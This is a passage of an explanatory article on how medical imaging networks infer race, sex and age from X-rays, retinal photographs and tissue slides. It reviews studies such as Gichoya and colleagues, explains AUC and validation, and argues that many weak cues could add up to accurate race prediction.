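# Why it is hard to identify how medical AI infers race, sex and other protected attributes

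## What networks can tell about a patient from a medical image

A neural network can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, though radiologists know of no sign in the image that would let them do the same. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed this on three large American collections of chest X-rays, with networks scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Race is a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic, like sex or age, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Predicting such an attribute from data that does not state it is called attribute inference. Researchers have done it with X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and in several of these cases they still do not know which features of the image make the prediction possible.

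Self-reported race is the racial category that a patient gives or has on record. Gichoya and colleagues treat it as a social, political and legal construct and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. This makes it more surprising that the label, which depends on how people see themselves and how others see them, correlates with something in the pixels of an X-ray.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years in chest imaging, to mark the sex, age group and race of patients in 480 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, balanced across the groups. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. A simple classifier, working from the output of an existing chest X-ray network, scored 0.78 at identifying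 the Black patients in the same images. None of the radiologists had practised the task, so the test cannot show whether people could learn it, but an ordinary career in radiology evidently does not teach it.

### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible label. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) explains how one is trained. The study's network had 22 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, which started out random. The training program fed in an image, compared the network's output with the known label (such as the patient's recorded sex), and shifted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeated this for every image in the collection.

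People choose the images and labels used to train a network, but they do not specify which features it should use. The network can use any pattern in the pixels that reduces its error, whether the pattern comes from the patient's body, the imaging machine or the habits of the person who took the image. A network can therefore succeed at a task without its makers or anyone else learning how it does so.

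Nor does it help much to open the network up. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual layout. The image passes through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, which are the network's internal features for that image. The last layer, the prediction layer, gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

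score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number into that range, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray network that turns each image into 768 such features. None of them has a name like "heart size" or "rib density", because training doesn't require names. Someone with full access to the network can therefore read every feature and weight and still have no description of a visible sign.

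RAD-DINO is a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of images so that others can reuse its features for many tasks. A hospital or company then only needs to train a small classifier on those features. Any information the features contain about the patient is available to every such classifier.

### What the scores measure

The scores quoted so far are values of AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient from the group in question a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from outside it, with ties counting half. Peng (2018) explains in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* that a result of 0.70 meant that, given the retinal photographs of one patient who later had a major cardiovascular event and another who did not, the algorithm picked out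 the right one 70% of the time.

A model with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the patients it assigns to a small group. Black patients make up about 5% of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. A classifier with an AUC of 0.96 could correctly classify roughly 90% of Black patients and 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it would label 45 of the 50 Black patients as Black, but also 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the patients it labeled as Black would not be. An AUC this high is excellent evidence that the images carry information about race, but much weaker evidence that the prediction for a single patient is reliable.

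The source of the test images also matters. In internal validation, researchers test the model on patients held back from the same dataset. This can reveal whether a model has memorised its training images, but it cannot reveal whether the model depends on a peculiarity of the source, because the test images share that peculiarity. In external validation, researchers test the model on data from an institution or dataset that it was not trained on.

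*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on photographs from UK Biobank, a British study of mostly healthy volunteers. The network gave the correct sex for 86.5% of the UK Biobank images held back from training, but for only 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London. Moorfields used a different camera, but its patients also had far more eye disease, which seems to account for most of the drop. Accuracy on the Moorfields photographs was 85.4% in eyes with a healthy fovea (the central spot of sharpest vision) and 69.4% in eyes with a diseased one.

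When a model remains accurate at a new institution, its cue cannot be entirely specific to the original one. The cue might still be something the two institutions share, such as a way of imaging certain patients. External validation therefore rules out many explanations but does not identify the correct one.

### From retinal photographs to X-rays

The retinal work came first. Poplin and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to see whether the eye held information about heart risk. The photographs came from UK Biobank and from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average, whereas guessing the mean age for everyone would have been off by about seven. They distinguished smokers from non-smokers with an AUC of 0.71 and men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The result for sex was the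 one that startled eye specialists. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. A later study, *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, also reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex.

Both test sets in the Poplin study came from the same two sources as the training data, so the validation was internal by the definition above, although the paper calls the test sets independent. The networks also predicted ethnicity, which the paper reports in a single sentence. Their score for agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.60 on the British data and 0.75 on the American data.

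Race became the main subject in July 2021 with the preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), which later became the Gichoya paper. Some of the team had already found that diagnostic networks made more mistakes on some racial groups than on others, and it was unclear how that could happen if the images held no information about race. So the team tested whether networks could predict race directly, first from chest X-rays and then from other kinds of image.

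| Type of image | AUC, same source as training | AUC, other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |
| X-ray of the neck | 0.91 | not tested |
| X-ray of the hand | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper prints both) | not tested |

The chest X-ray figures cover Asian, Black and White patients, comparing each group with the other two. The other rows separate only Black from White patients, and the CT and mammogram figures combine all the images from one examination. The mammograms for training and testing all came from Emory University, although the abstract lists mammography among the externally validated results. The strong evidence is therefore for chest X-rays, where networks trained on images from any one of three hospital systems also worked on images from the other two. Gichoya and colleagues then tested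 many possible explanations and found none that accounted for the result.

Current models still carry this information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined six foundation models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. A simple classifier could predict sex from the models' features with an AUC of 0.94 and distinguish Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) found information about age and sex in all six of the retinal and chest X-ray models he tested.

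### Which cases are surprising

Some of these results are unsurprising. Breast tissue casts a shadow on a chest X-ray, and men and women differ on average in the size of the heart and ribcage. With age, the aorta stiffens and calcifies and the spine degenerates. Radiologists know these signs, which is presumably why the three in Yang's study identified sex well. The network, however, was much better than the radiologists at predicting age.

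Korot and colleagues write that clinicians know of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. Earlier studies had reported differences in retinal thickness and blood flow, but their findings disagreed, and none had given doctors a sign they could use to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Similarly, researchers knew of some average differences between racial groups, such as in bone density, but nobody had a sign for telling an individual patient's race from a radiograph.

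Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients of a New York hospital system. Averaged over organs, the AUC was 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. Sex was easiest to predict from stomach tissue, with an AUC of 0.97. Biologists described sex-related features in the nuclei of certain cells more than 70 years ago, but that finding would hardly lead a pathologist to expect such a high AUC from a stomach biopsy. Chen and colleagues caution that predictability alone does not identify the cause.

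Whether a case is expected or unexpected depends on what people already know. Researchers have a candidate sign to test in an expected case, but must first find one in an unexpected case. Even a sign that people already know needs testing, because the network could use any other regularity in the image. For example, radiologists can tell sex from the outline of the chest, but that does not prove that a network uses the outline.

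### Why the mechanism matters

The most pressing concern is fairness. Suppose a diagnosis is less common among Black patients in the training data, perhaps because doctors have missed it more often. Glocker and colleagues note that if race is easier to extract from an X-ray than the disease is, a network may learn to rely on race. This would be a shortcut, a predictive rule that depends on an association in the data and fails when that association is absent. Banerjee and colleagues add that human oversight would offer little protection. If a network used race to misclassify every Black patient, a radiologist checking its work from the same images could not notice.

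This worry is about what could happen. Finding information about race in a network's features does not show that its diagnoses depend on race. The worry is still relevant to current products. In September, Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, reportedly one of the first such products.

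A hospital can compare a network's error rates between groups and act on any gap without knowing how the network tells the groups apart. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits, and say that the ability to predict race is not in itself the important issue. But an audit describes one model on one set of patients. Predicting whether a gap will persist when the hospital replaces an imaging machine requires knowing which cue the network uses. The gap may change if the cue is a contrast setting on the old machine, but will probably stay if the cue is anatomical.

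The same goes for diagnostic models in general. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When Sharma removed the information about age and sex from retinal models, their glaucoma predictions got worse. He points out that the models could have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, or the signs of disease and age could overlap. The first kind of model would raise false alarms about healthy old people and the second need not, but the drop in accuracy looks the same either way. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* raises a similar doubt about networks that predict blood pressure from the retina, which are to some extent predicting age and sex.

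Peng presented the retinal results as a possible new method of scientific discovery, in which a network finds an association and researchers work out what explains it. This idea has some precedent. In MIT News' *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images*, Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, describes networks that learned from patients' own reports of pain and used X-rays to find sources of knee pain that radiologists had missed and that disproportionately affect Black patients.

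An unexplained difference between male and female retinas might also turn out to be new anatomy. That conclusion requires much more caution with race, because race is a social label and groups can differ in which hospitals they attend, how ill they are when they arrive and how staff position them for the image. *RadDiff* (2026) tries to describe in words how X-rays of White and Asian patients differ, with the stated aim of finding confounding factors of this sort rather than biological differences. If such factors explain the predictions, the discovery will be about how hospitals select and image their patients.

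## What "the mechanism" can refer to

People use the word "mechanism" for the answers to three different questions about how a network predicts race from an X-ray: which property of the image carries the information (the signal), what the network does to the pixels to extract that information (the computation), and why the property differs between groups in these data (the origin). A good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered.

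### An invented example

Suppose a hospital X-rays most patients standing up, but uses a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. It does this for 40% of patients in group A and 20% in group B. A standing patient faces the detector, with the X-ray tube some way behind. For a patient in bed, staff slide the detector under the back and place the tube above the chest, much closer. X-rays spread out from the tube, so every shadow is larger than the object that casts it:

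magnification = (distance from tube to detector) / (distance from tube to object)

The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so it is further from the detector when the patient is in bed. For a chest 24 cm deep and 29 cm wide, with a heart 13 cm wide centred 8 cm from the front, the heart's shadow is 44% as wide as the chest's when the patient is standing and the tube is 180 cm from the detector. It is 47% as wide when the patient is in bed and the tube is at 100 cm.

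The signal is the projection geometry, which affects the relative size of everything in the image. The computation might compare heart width with chest width. The origin is that patients in group A more often arrive at the hospital as emergencies.

The same signal could have a different origin. Perhaps the two groups are equally ill, but group A lives near an emergency department that X-rays everyone in bed. Or perhaps the hospital treats both groups identically, and the researchers who compiled the dataset happened to take more of group A's images from intensive care. The images and the trained network could be the same in every case. But better access to early treatment would help only if group A really was arriving sicker, and proper sampling would remove the cue only if the researchers' sampling had produced it.

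The signal can also change while its origin stays the same. Suppose the hospital buys portable machines that reproduce the standing geometry, but patients in group A are still more often imaged in bed. Bedside images might still show monitoring wires or a printed label reading "portable", and a network trained on the new images could use those instead of the geometry.

The computation can vary too. A second network might detect the beam's direction from the height of the collarbones above the lungs. It would usually agree with the network that compares widths, but only the network that compares widths could misjudge the direction because a standing patient has an enlarged heart. So we can know that a network compares widths without knowing whether it is responding to geometry or to heart disease. Human readers face a similar ambiguity. A radiologist labelling images for *Mask of Truth* (2025)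 noted that the diagnosis for one image depended heavily on the beam's direction.

A network that recognised every bedside image and used no other cue would have an AUC of 0.60, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two percentages. An AUC of 0.95 would require a difference of 90 percentage points. Researchers have found real differences in how hospitals image racial groups, but a difference as small as the one in the invented example could explain only a small part of the published results.

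### Two partial answers

*RadDiff* proposes a signal. It trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and reached about 75% accuracy. It then kept the White and Asian images that the classifier labelled with more than 95% confidence, and used a language model to propose differences between the two sets and another model to rank them. The White set had more implanted ports (devices for giving drugs into a vein) and more breathing tubes ending at a particular height in the windpipe. The paper concludes that "non-biological confounders" largely drive the prediction of race.

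That conclusion goes too far. The differences listed for White patients also include large hiatal hernias and overinflated lungs, which are features of the patient, not the procedure. A list of differences between two sets of images also doesn't show that the classifier used them. One test would be whether its accuracy fell among patients without ports or tubes. The list itself may be wrong, since the system's top-ranked description was right 47% of the time on test cases with a known answer. Even if the classifier did use the ports, it would be unclear why White patients had them more often. They might have had more cancer, or better access to treatment for it.

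Research on health insurance has the opposite gap, since it suggests several possible origins but no definite signal. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, predicted patients' insurance type with an AUC of 0.70. They suspected that the network was estimating age, which is a good predictor of insurance type in the United States because people over 65 generally have public cover.

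Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, removed that explanation by using only patients under 65 and only images labelled as normal and free of medical devices. They still got an AUC of about 0.70, which fell to 0.50 when they assigned the insurance labels at random. Training on White patients alone barely changed the result in the larger of their two datasets, and classifiers given only age, sex and race reached 0.59 at best.

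In their abstract, they suggest that the network picks up traces of equipment, clinical environments or care pathways. In the discussion in their 2025 preprint, they lean instead towards the idea that stress, nutrition and illness leave faint marks on the body. They argue that differences between hospitals cannot fully explain the results, because the best ones came from a single hospital. But one hospital has many departments and machines, and the images included both beam directions, so something like the invented example could still be happening.

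### What a race label records

The origin question is why an image property is associated with a label, so the answer depends on what the label records. Gichoya and colleagues, who define race as a social construct, chose self-reported race because they were concerned with discrimination, where "the vector of harm is not genetic ancestry". A doctor who treats Black patients worse is reacting to their perceived race, and almost certainly has no genetic data on them. The team still lists its reliance on self-report as the study's most important limitation.

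In practice, the race label is cruder than the definition. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded in different ways, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans. Race was unknown for 28% of the patients in CheXpert. The networks therefore classified only patients with a usable entry, using two or three administrative categories.

The same category can also cover different people. In *To which reference class do you belong?*, Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024) predicted self-reported race from brain scans, using scores for how far each brain region departed from a norm. Average AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. "Asian" mostly meant South Asian in their British dataset and probably East Asian in their American one, so a classifier that picks out "Asian" brains in both could be detecting two unrelated things. Their own answer to the question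 "What exactly are we predicting?" is an identity bound up with unmeasured exposures, including racism.

Genetic ancestry is an estimate, from DNA, of the populations a person descends from. It overlaps only partly with self-reported race. *SNVstory* (2024) describes a program that infers ancestry, which its developers ran on data from 293 people who had had clinical genetic tests. Of the 37 people whom the program assigned to the African group, 20 were Black or African American according to their records, 15 were bi- or multiracial and two were White. Race and ancestry are still strongly associated. In *Genetic ancestry superpopulations show distinct prevalence and outcomes* (2025), a study of 1,452 children with tumours of the brain or spinal cord, reported race and ancestry group were clearly related. The study assigned about 88% of the children to a single ancestry group with more than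 90% probability.

A race label therefore need not correspond to any single biological variable. A network could be using a physical trait linked to ancestry for some patients and a habit of the radiology department for others. Researchers could try to separate these by collecting X-rays, race labels and DNA from the same people. If, among Black patients at one hospital, the network's score for "Black" rose with each patient's share of African ancestry, a bodily signal would be more likely but not certain, because ancestry also correlates with skin colour and so perhaps with treatment. Neither Gichoya's team nor Rutherford's used genetic data, so their results cannot show how much ancestry contributes.

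### What a sex label records

Recorded sex is an easier case, at least on a chest X-ray, because known anatomical differences could provide the signal. Jabbour and colleagues identified female patients almost perfectly in three datasets. A map of the regions that most influenced one prediction highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades, roughly where an anatomist would expect to find such differences.

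It is not always clear what a sex label records. AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye* reported that a team led by Jason Adleberg had predicted "biological sex" with an AUC of 0.999. When the team published its research, Ridley's *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* described the label as self-reported gender. The two agree for most patients, so a nearly perfect AUC doesn't show which one the records contain. The difference would matter for a transgender patient whose hormone treatment has changed their breast tissue but not their skeleton, and two networks with the same AUC could disagree about that patient.

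### Does accurate prediction show that race is biological?

The results invite an argument that race must be biological after all. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Networks predict self-reported race accurately, even at hospitals that supplied none of the training images.
2. They could not do this unless the images differed between racial groups.
3. An X-ray is a picture of the body, so the bodies must differ.
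4. Bodily differences that appear at several hospitals must be inborn.
5. If racial groups differ from birth, race is a biological category.

Quillette's *Who Will Save Us From Racist AI?* (2021) defends a similar view. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author of the Gichoya study, had written that a model which recognises race "has learned something wrong". The essay replies that this makes sense only if race has no biological correlates, and argues that such correlates are the rule. It acknowledges that the algorithm might be measuring some unknown proxy.

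The accuracy is real, and it does follow that the images differ. But an X-ray shows how staff took it as well as the body, so the differences may not come from the body. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans, and the networks were surprisingly accurate. When AI finds such associations, Hill told Ocean State Media, "we presume it must be from something in the physiology". Beer drinkers may well differ from other people in sex or weight, and some of that may show in a knee, but nobody would conclude that beer drinkers have a distinct type of knee.

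A defender of the argument can point to external validation, which Gichoya and colleagues take to suggest that their models do not rely on local quirks of imaging. They add that two of their datasets came from places where all patients went through the same process, "presumably independently of race". That presumption is disputed. James Zou, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023), points out that staff in two imaging rooms of one hospital may have learned to use different angles or exposure times. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warn that a shortcut can pass external validation.

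A technical cue can separate two groups as sharply as a bodily one. If everyone in one group had a pacemaker and nobody in the other did, a network could reach an AUC of 1. So the defender can't conclude that an AUC of 0.98 is too high for any social or technical cue just because insurance only reaches 0.70. A high AUC does rule out a weak cue acting alone.

An anatomical signal can have a social origin rather than an inborn one, because work, diet, illness and medical care all change bodies. *RIDDLE* (Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky, 2018) estimated race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories, without any images. Those histories reflect inheritance, but also living conditions and who gets a diagnosis.

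Even an inherited difference would not make race a biological category. Quillette's example is sickle cell trait, which in the United States is found mainly in Black people. Most Black Americans do not carry it, and it does not tell us where to draw the boundaries between races. Taylor (2021), writing about the preprint in the *London Review of Books*, notes that gene frequencies change gradually from place to place and do not fall into natural sets. A classifier can still predict race accurately by combining many slight differences.

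Some philosophers, including Michael Hardimon and Quayshawn Spencer, defend a modest biological view of race. They hold that our ordinary racial categories refer to something biological, but do not claim that race explains very much. In *Is Race (Minimally) Biologically Real?*, Kalewold (2025) argues against both. Even if Hardimon and Spencer are right, we still don't know what the network is detecting.

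People can just as easily overreach in the other direction, by dismissing biological explanations. Quillette quotes a Stanford dermatologist who took the preprint to show that "none of the biological attributes are predictive of race", but the study tested only a handful of attributes, such as body mass index and breast density, and some of them crudely. King's College London, discussing the prediction of race from heart scans, calls race in data "a social signal, not a biological truth". That is a fair description of the label, but a social label can correlate with an anatomical difference in the image. Zou says there is no evidence that the networks are detecting biological differences. While the signal remains unidentified, this is only weak evidence against them.

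## Why ruling out explanations one by one did not find the cue

Gichoya and colleagues listed ways in which a network might work out a patient's race, such as by using body build, disease, bone density or a marker in the corner of the film, and tested them one by one. None of the tests identified the cue. Many ordinary cues working together could have produced much the same results, so the results don't show that the cue is stranger than anything on the list.

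### The networks and the data

Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston (53,073 patients); CheXpert, from Stanford (65,400); and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). Black patients made up 17% of the Boston collection, 5% of Stanford's and 47% of Emory's. Most of the collections for other body parts were much smaller. The hand X-rays came from 691 people, and the CT scans used for training came from 512.

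The networks were ResNet34, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, all standard designs that anyone can download. The team took versions already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on X-rays with race labels. ResNet34 produced the main results, with AUCs of about 0.97 or more within each collection and 0.91 or more at the other two institutions. The lowest scores were for Asian patients at Emory, who made up less than 4% of the patients there.

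DenseNet121 did slightly worse, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94 on the Boston images in the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues. Most of the tests described below used DenseNet121 on Boston images, so the right baseline for their results is 0.94, not the headline figure of 0.98.

### Predicting race without the image

The simplest way to test a suspected proxy is to try predicting race from it without the image. The team trained a statistical model to tell Black from White patients using the body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) of 25,000 Stanford patients. When tested on another 7,515 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.55. Because doctors might have recorded body mass index more often for one group, the team also tried predicting race from whether the record contained a figure, which gave an AUC of 0.52.

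Breast density was no better at predicting race, with an AUC of 0.54 on its own and 0.61 combined with age, while the network given the mammograms reached 0.81. To test disease as an explanation, the team used the 14 labels that come with the Boston and Stanford X-rays, including "no finding" and "support devices". The best AUC from these labels was 0.61 in Boston and 0.57 at Stanford.

Finally, the team combined age, sex, disease and body build for the Emory patients. A simple weighted sum of these variables had an AUC of 0.65, and two more flexible methods, which can use combinations of variables, had 0.64. Networks given the Emory X-rays scored at least 0.97 for Black patients.

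The team also held a variable roughly constant and checked whether a network could still predict race. Networks trained and tested within one of four body-mass groups had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.98. A network trained on 35,307 images labelled "no finding" and tested on 18,362 more had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95. Training on men and women separately also made little difference.

Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar test of the idea that discrimination and hardship leave marks on the body. If such marks build up over a lifetime, race should be easier to predict in older patients. They split the Boston patients into five age groups and found no significant difference in scores. The scores rose slightly, from 0.90–0.92 at ages 20 to 40 to 0.95–0.96 at ages 60 to 80, but the older group also had almost five times as many training images. The test therefore can't rule out a small effect of age, and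 it would miss any marks that form in childhood and then stay the same.

One result that doesn't fit the pattern is in a summary table in the journal article, which gives an AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on Boston images with an equal distribution of diseases. The article's main text doesn't discuss this result or give the number of images, and the preprint doesn't include the run. At face value, the drop suggests that disease contributes a lot to the prediction.

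But balancing a dataset means discarding images, and the Boston collection had only 1,935 Asian patients. The training set may have become so small that the network would have done badly whatever cue it used. The "no finding" result also counts against disease as the explanation, since the AUC barely changed when all the patients had the same label. The team could have found out which explanation was right by training another network on equally few images without balancing the diseases.

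### Predicting race from damaged images

The remaining tests damaged the images to find out where in them the information lay. Some used filters. Any image is a sum of patterns ranging from coarse ones, which make up broad areas of light and dark, to fine ones, which make up edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse patterns, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones.

Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the filter had removed almost everything but the broadest shapes. Those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The anatomy was not necessarily gone, because a high-pass filter preserves the edges of ribs and organs, often at a contrast too faint for people to see.

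The table gives the other main results on the Boston images, from the preprint and its supplement. The ranges cover the three racial groups, with two exceptions. The row on bright pixels is for Black patients only. The rows on squares are for distinguishing White patients from everyone else, and their ranges cover the different squares.

| Change to the image | Network trained on changed images? | AUC |
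|---|---|---|
| None (DenseNet121) | – | 0.93–0.94 |
| None, 320 × 320 pixels (ResNet34) | – | 0.97 |
| Shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels (ResNet34) | yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Shrunk to 80 × 80 pixels (ResNet34) | yes | 0.90–0.92 |
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels (ResNet34) | yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Bright pixels capped at 60% of full brightness | yes | 0.96 |
| One of nine squares blanked out | yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one of nine squares kept | yes | 0.60–0.88 |
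| Random noise added | no | 0.64–0.72 |
| Blurred | no | 0.59–0.64 |
| Lungs blanked out | no | 0.85–0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs blanked out | no | 0.68–0.74 |

The text of the preprint and the journal article gives higher figures than the table for noise (0.74 to 0.80) and blur (0.64 to 0.72). The text's range for blur is identical to the table's range for noise, so either the text or the table probably contains an error.

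An image of 4 × 4 pixels has only 16 grey values, each the average of a sixteenth of the picture. It is too coarse to show the texture of bone or the outline of a rib, but it can show that one patient's shoulders fill more of the frame than another's, or that one film is darker than another. At Emory, those 16 values predicted race about as well as age, sex, disease and body build combined, though far less well than the full image.

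Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of pixels to test whether the model was using bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients. Bone appears bright on an X-ray, so the cap should hide differences in density. But it doesn't hide the shape of the bones, and the team acknowledges that it had no way to check how much bone remained visible.

They also write that performance on one ninth of the image was usually "almost identical" to performance on the whole image. This overstates the similarity, because although the three squares along the top scored 0.87 or 0.88, the middle row scored 0.81 or 0.82 and the square at the bottom centre only 0.60.

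### The argument from elimination

The argument against the proxies is that if a network recognised race from body build, body build alone should predict race about as well as the X-ray does. It doesn't, and neither do disease, breast density or age, so the network must be using something else. Similarly, if the cue lay in one part of the image or at one level of detail, removing that part or level should ruin the prediction, but no such removal did.

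In their abstract, Gichoya and colleagues state that the prediction is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". In the discussion, they more cautiously allow that "an aggregation of these and other features could be partially responsible". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the results support only the second.

The tests do rule out some explanations. A marker in the top right corner of the film cannot be the only cue, because a network trained with that corner blanked out still scored 0.91. Recorded age, sex, disease labels and body mass index cannot together explain an AUC of 0.97. But the network works from the image, which may contain more information about a patient's body or illness than the records do.

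### What an X-ray shows that a record leaves out

Two patients with the same body mass index can have very different bodies. One may be muscular and broad in the chest, the other narrow with more fat around the waist, and an X-ray shows much of that difference. The AUC of 0.55 means that the index alone predicts race poorly, but a network could still learn more about race from body shape. Splitting patients into four body-mass groups doesn't remove differences in body shape.

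Disease labels can also leave out detail that the image contains. A label may record that a patient's heart is enlarged, but the X-ray shows by how much. Two groups could have the same proportion of enlarged hearts while one group had more severe cases. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, a report on removing identifying details from medical images, mentions disease severity and general health as possible explanations for how AI predicts race, but says the true explanation is unknown. Yes-or-no disease labels could not have tested these explanations.

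Whether a test rules out an explanation can depend on the variable it uses, as two tests of brightness show. When Gichoya's team tried to predict race from average pixel values for different tissues in the Boston images, they got an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that involved several members of the team, used brightness in more detail. It reduced each X-ray to a list of 255 numbers, giving the percentage of pixels at each level of grey but not their positions. These lists had an AUC of up to 0.62 on the Boston images, and 0.74 on images from the University of Minnesota. Brightness therefore did contain a usable signal, which was lost when pixel values were averaged.

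The highest figure in the follow-up, 0.77, needs more caution. It came from pooling the Boston images with those of three other institutions. The same type of model scored 0.60 on the Boston images alone and 0.66 on the other three institutions' images. Black patients accounted for about 18% of the Boston images and 40% of the rest, so a model could improve its score by recognising which images came from Boston.

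Burns and colleagues also found support for Gichoya's conclusion about body mass index. Networks given the full image identified race with an AUC of 0.99 but put patients into the correct body-mass category only about 48% of the time. Networks that predict body mass index so poorly are unlikely to be using it to infer race. They could still be using some other aspect of body shape, and Burns and colleagues point out that even their lists of grey levels retain traces of body build.

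### How weak cues add up

A variable that predicts race poorly by itself can still be part of a very accurate prediction. Suppose that some measurement has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each of two groups, with the same spread in both, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If we pick one patient from each group, the difference between their measurements will average d and have a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the patient from the higher group has the higher value is therefore

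AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.61, the best that the disease labels achieved, corresponds to a d of about 0.395. An AUC of 0.97 requires a d of about 2.66.

Now suppose that a network can measure several such cues, and that within each group they are independent of one another. The best way to combine them is a weighted sum, like the one in a network's prediction layer, with each standardised cue weighted by its own d. The average totals for the two groups then differ by d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ², and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that same sum. Dividing the first by the second gives the d of the combination, whose square is

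d² = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²

A cue with an AUC of 0.61 contributes 0.156 to this sum, and an AUC of 0.97 requires about 7.08, so about 45 such cues would be enough. Ten would give an AUC of 0.81, and twenty would give 0.89.

If Gichoya's team had tested these 45 cues the way it tested its own candidates, each cue alone would have had an AUC of 0.61, which looks much too weak to explain 0.97. Removing any one of them would have lowered the AUC by only about 0.0015, too little for any experiment in the study to detect. For example, DenseNet121 scored 0.94 for Black patients on the untouched images and 0.96 after the team capped the bright pixels. Capping can only remove information, so the 0.02 difference probably reflects chance or some detail of the training. A researcher could therefore test all 45 cues and rule out each one, even though together they produce the AUC of 0.97.

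The combined test at Emory partly answers this objection because it added several variables together. Its AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a d² of about 0.30, or 4% of what is needed. So if weak cues explain the prediction, most of them must be missing from the Emory test, including details of body shape and disease that records don't capture.

It is also unlikely that 45 cues would be independent. Features of the body tend to be correlated, and correlated cues carry some of the same information. If every pair of these cues had a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, and all of them pointed the same way, the 45 together would reach an AUC of only 0.79, and adding more cues like them could not raise it above 0.81. A smaller number of stronger cues is more plausible. Seven independent cues with an AUC of 0.77 each would be enough.

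Correlation can also help prediction, which further weakens the elimination argument, because a variable that cannot predict race on its own may still improve the prediction when combined with another. In a hypothetical example, heart width has an AUC of 0.61, while chest width is the same on average in both groups, so its AUC is 0.50 and it would look irrelevant if tested alone. But if the two have a correlation of 0.9 within each group, a network can use chest width to measure how wide a heart is relative to the patient's size. Together, the two measurements would have an AUC of 0.74.

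### Do age and sex carry the prediction?

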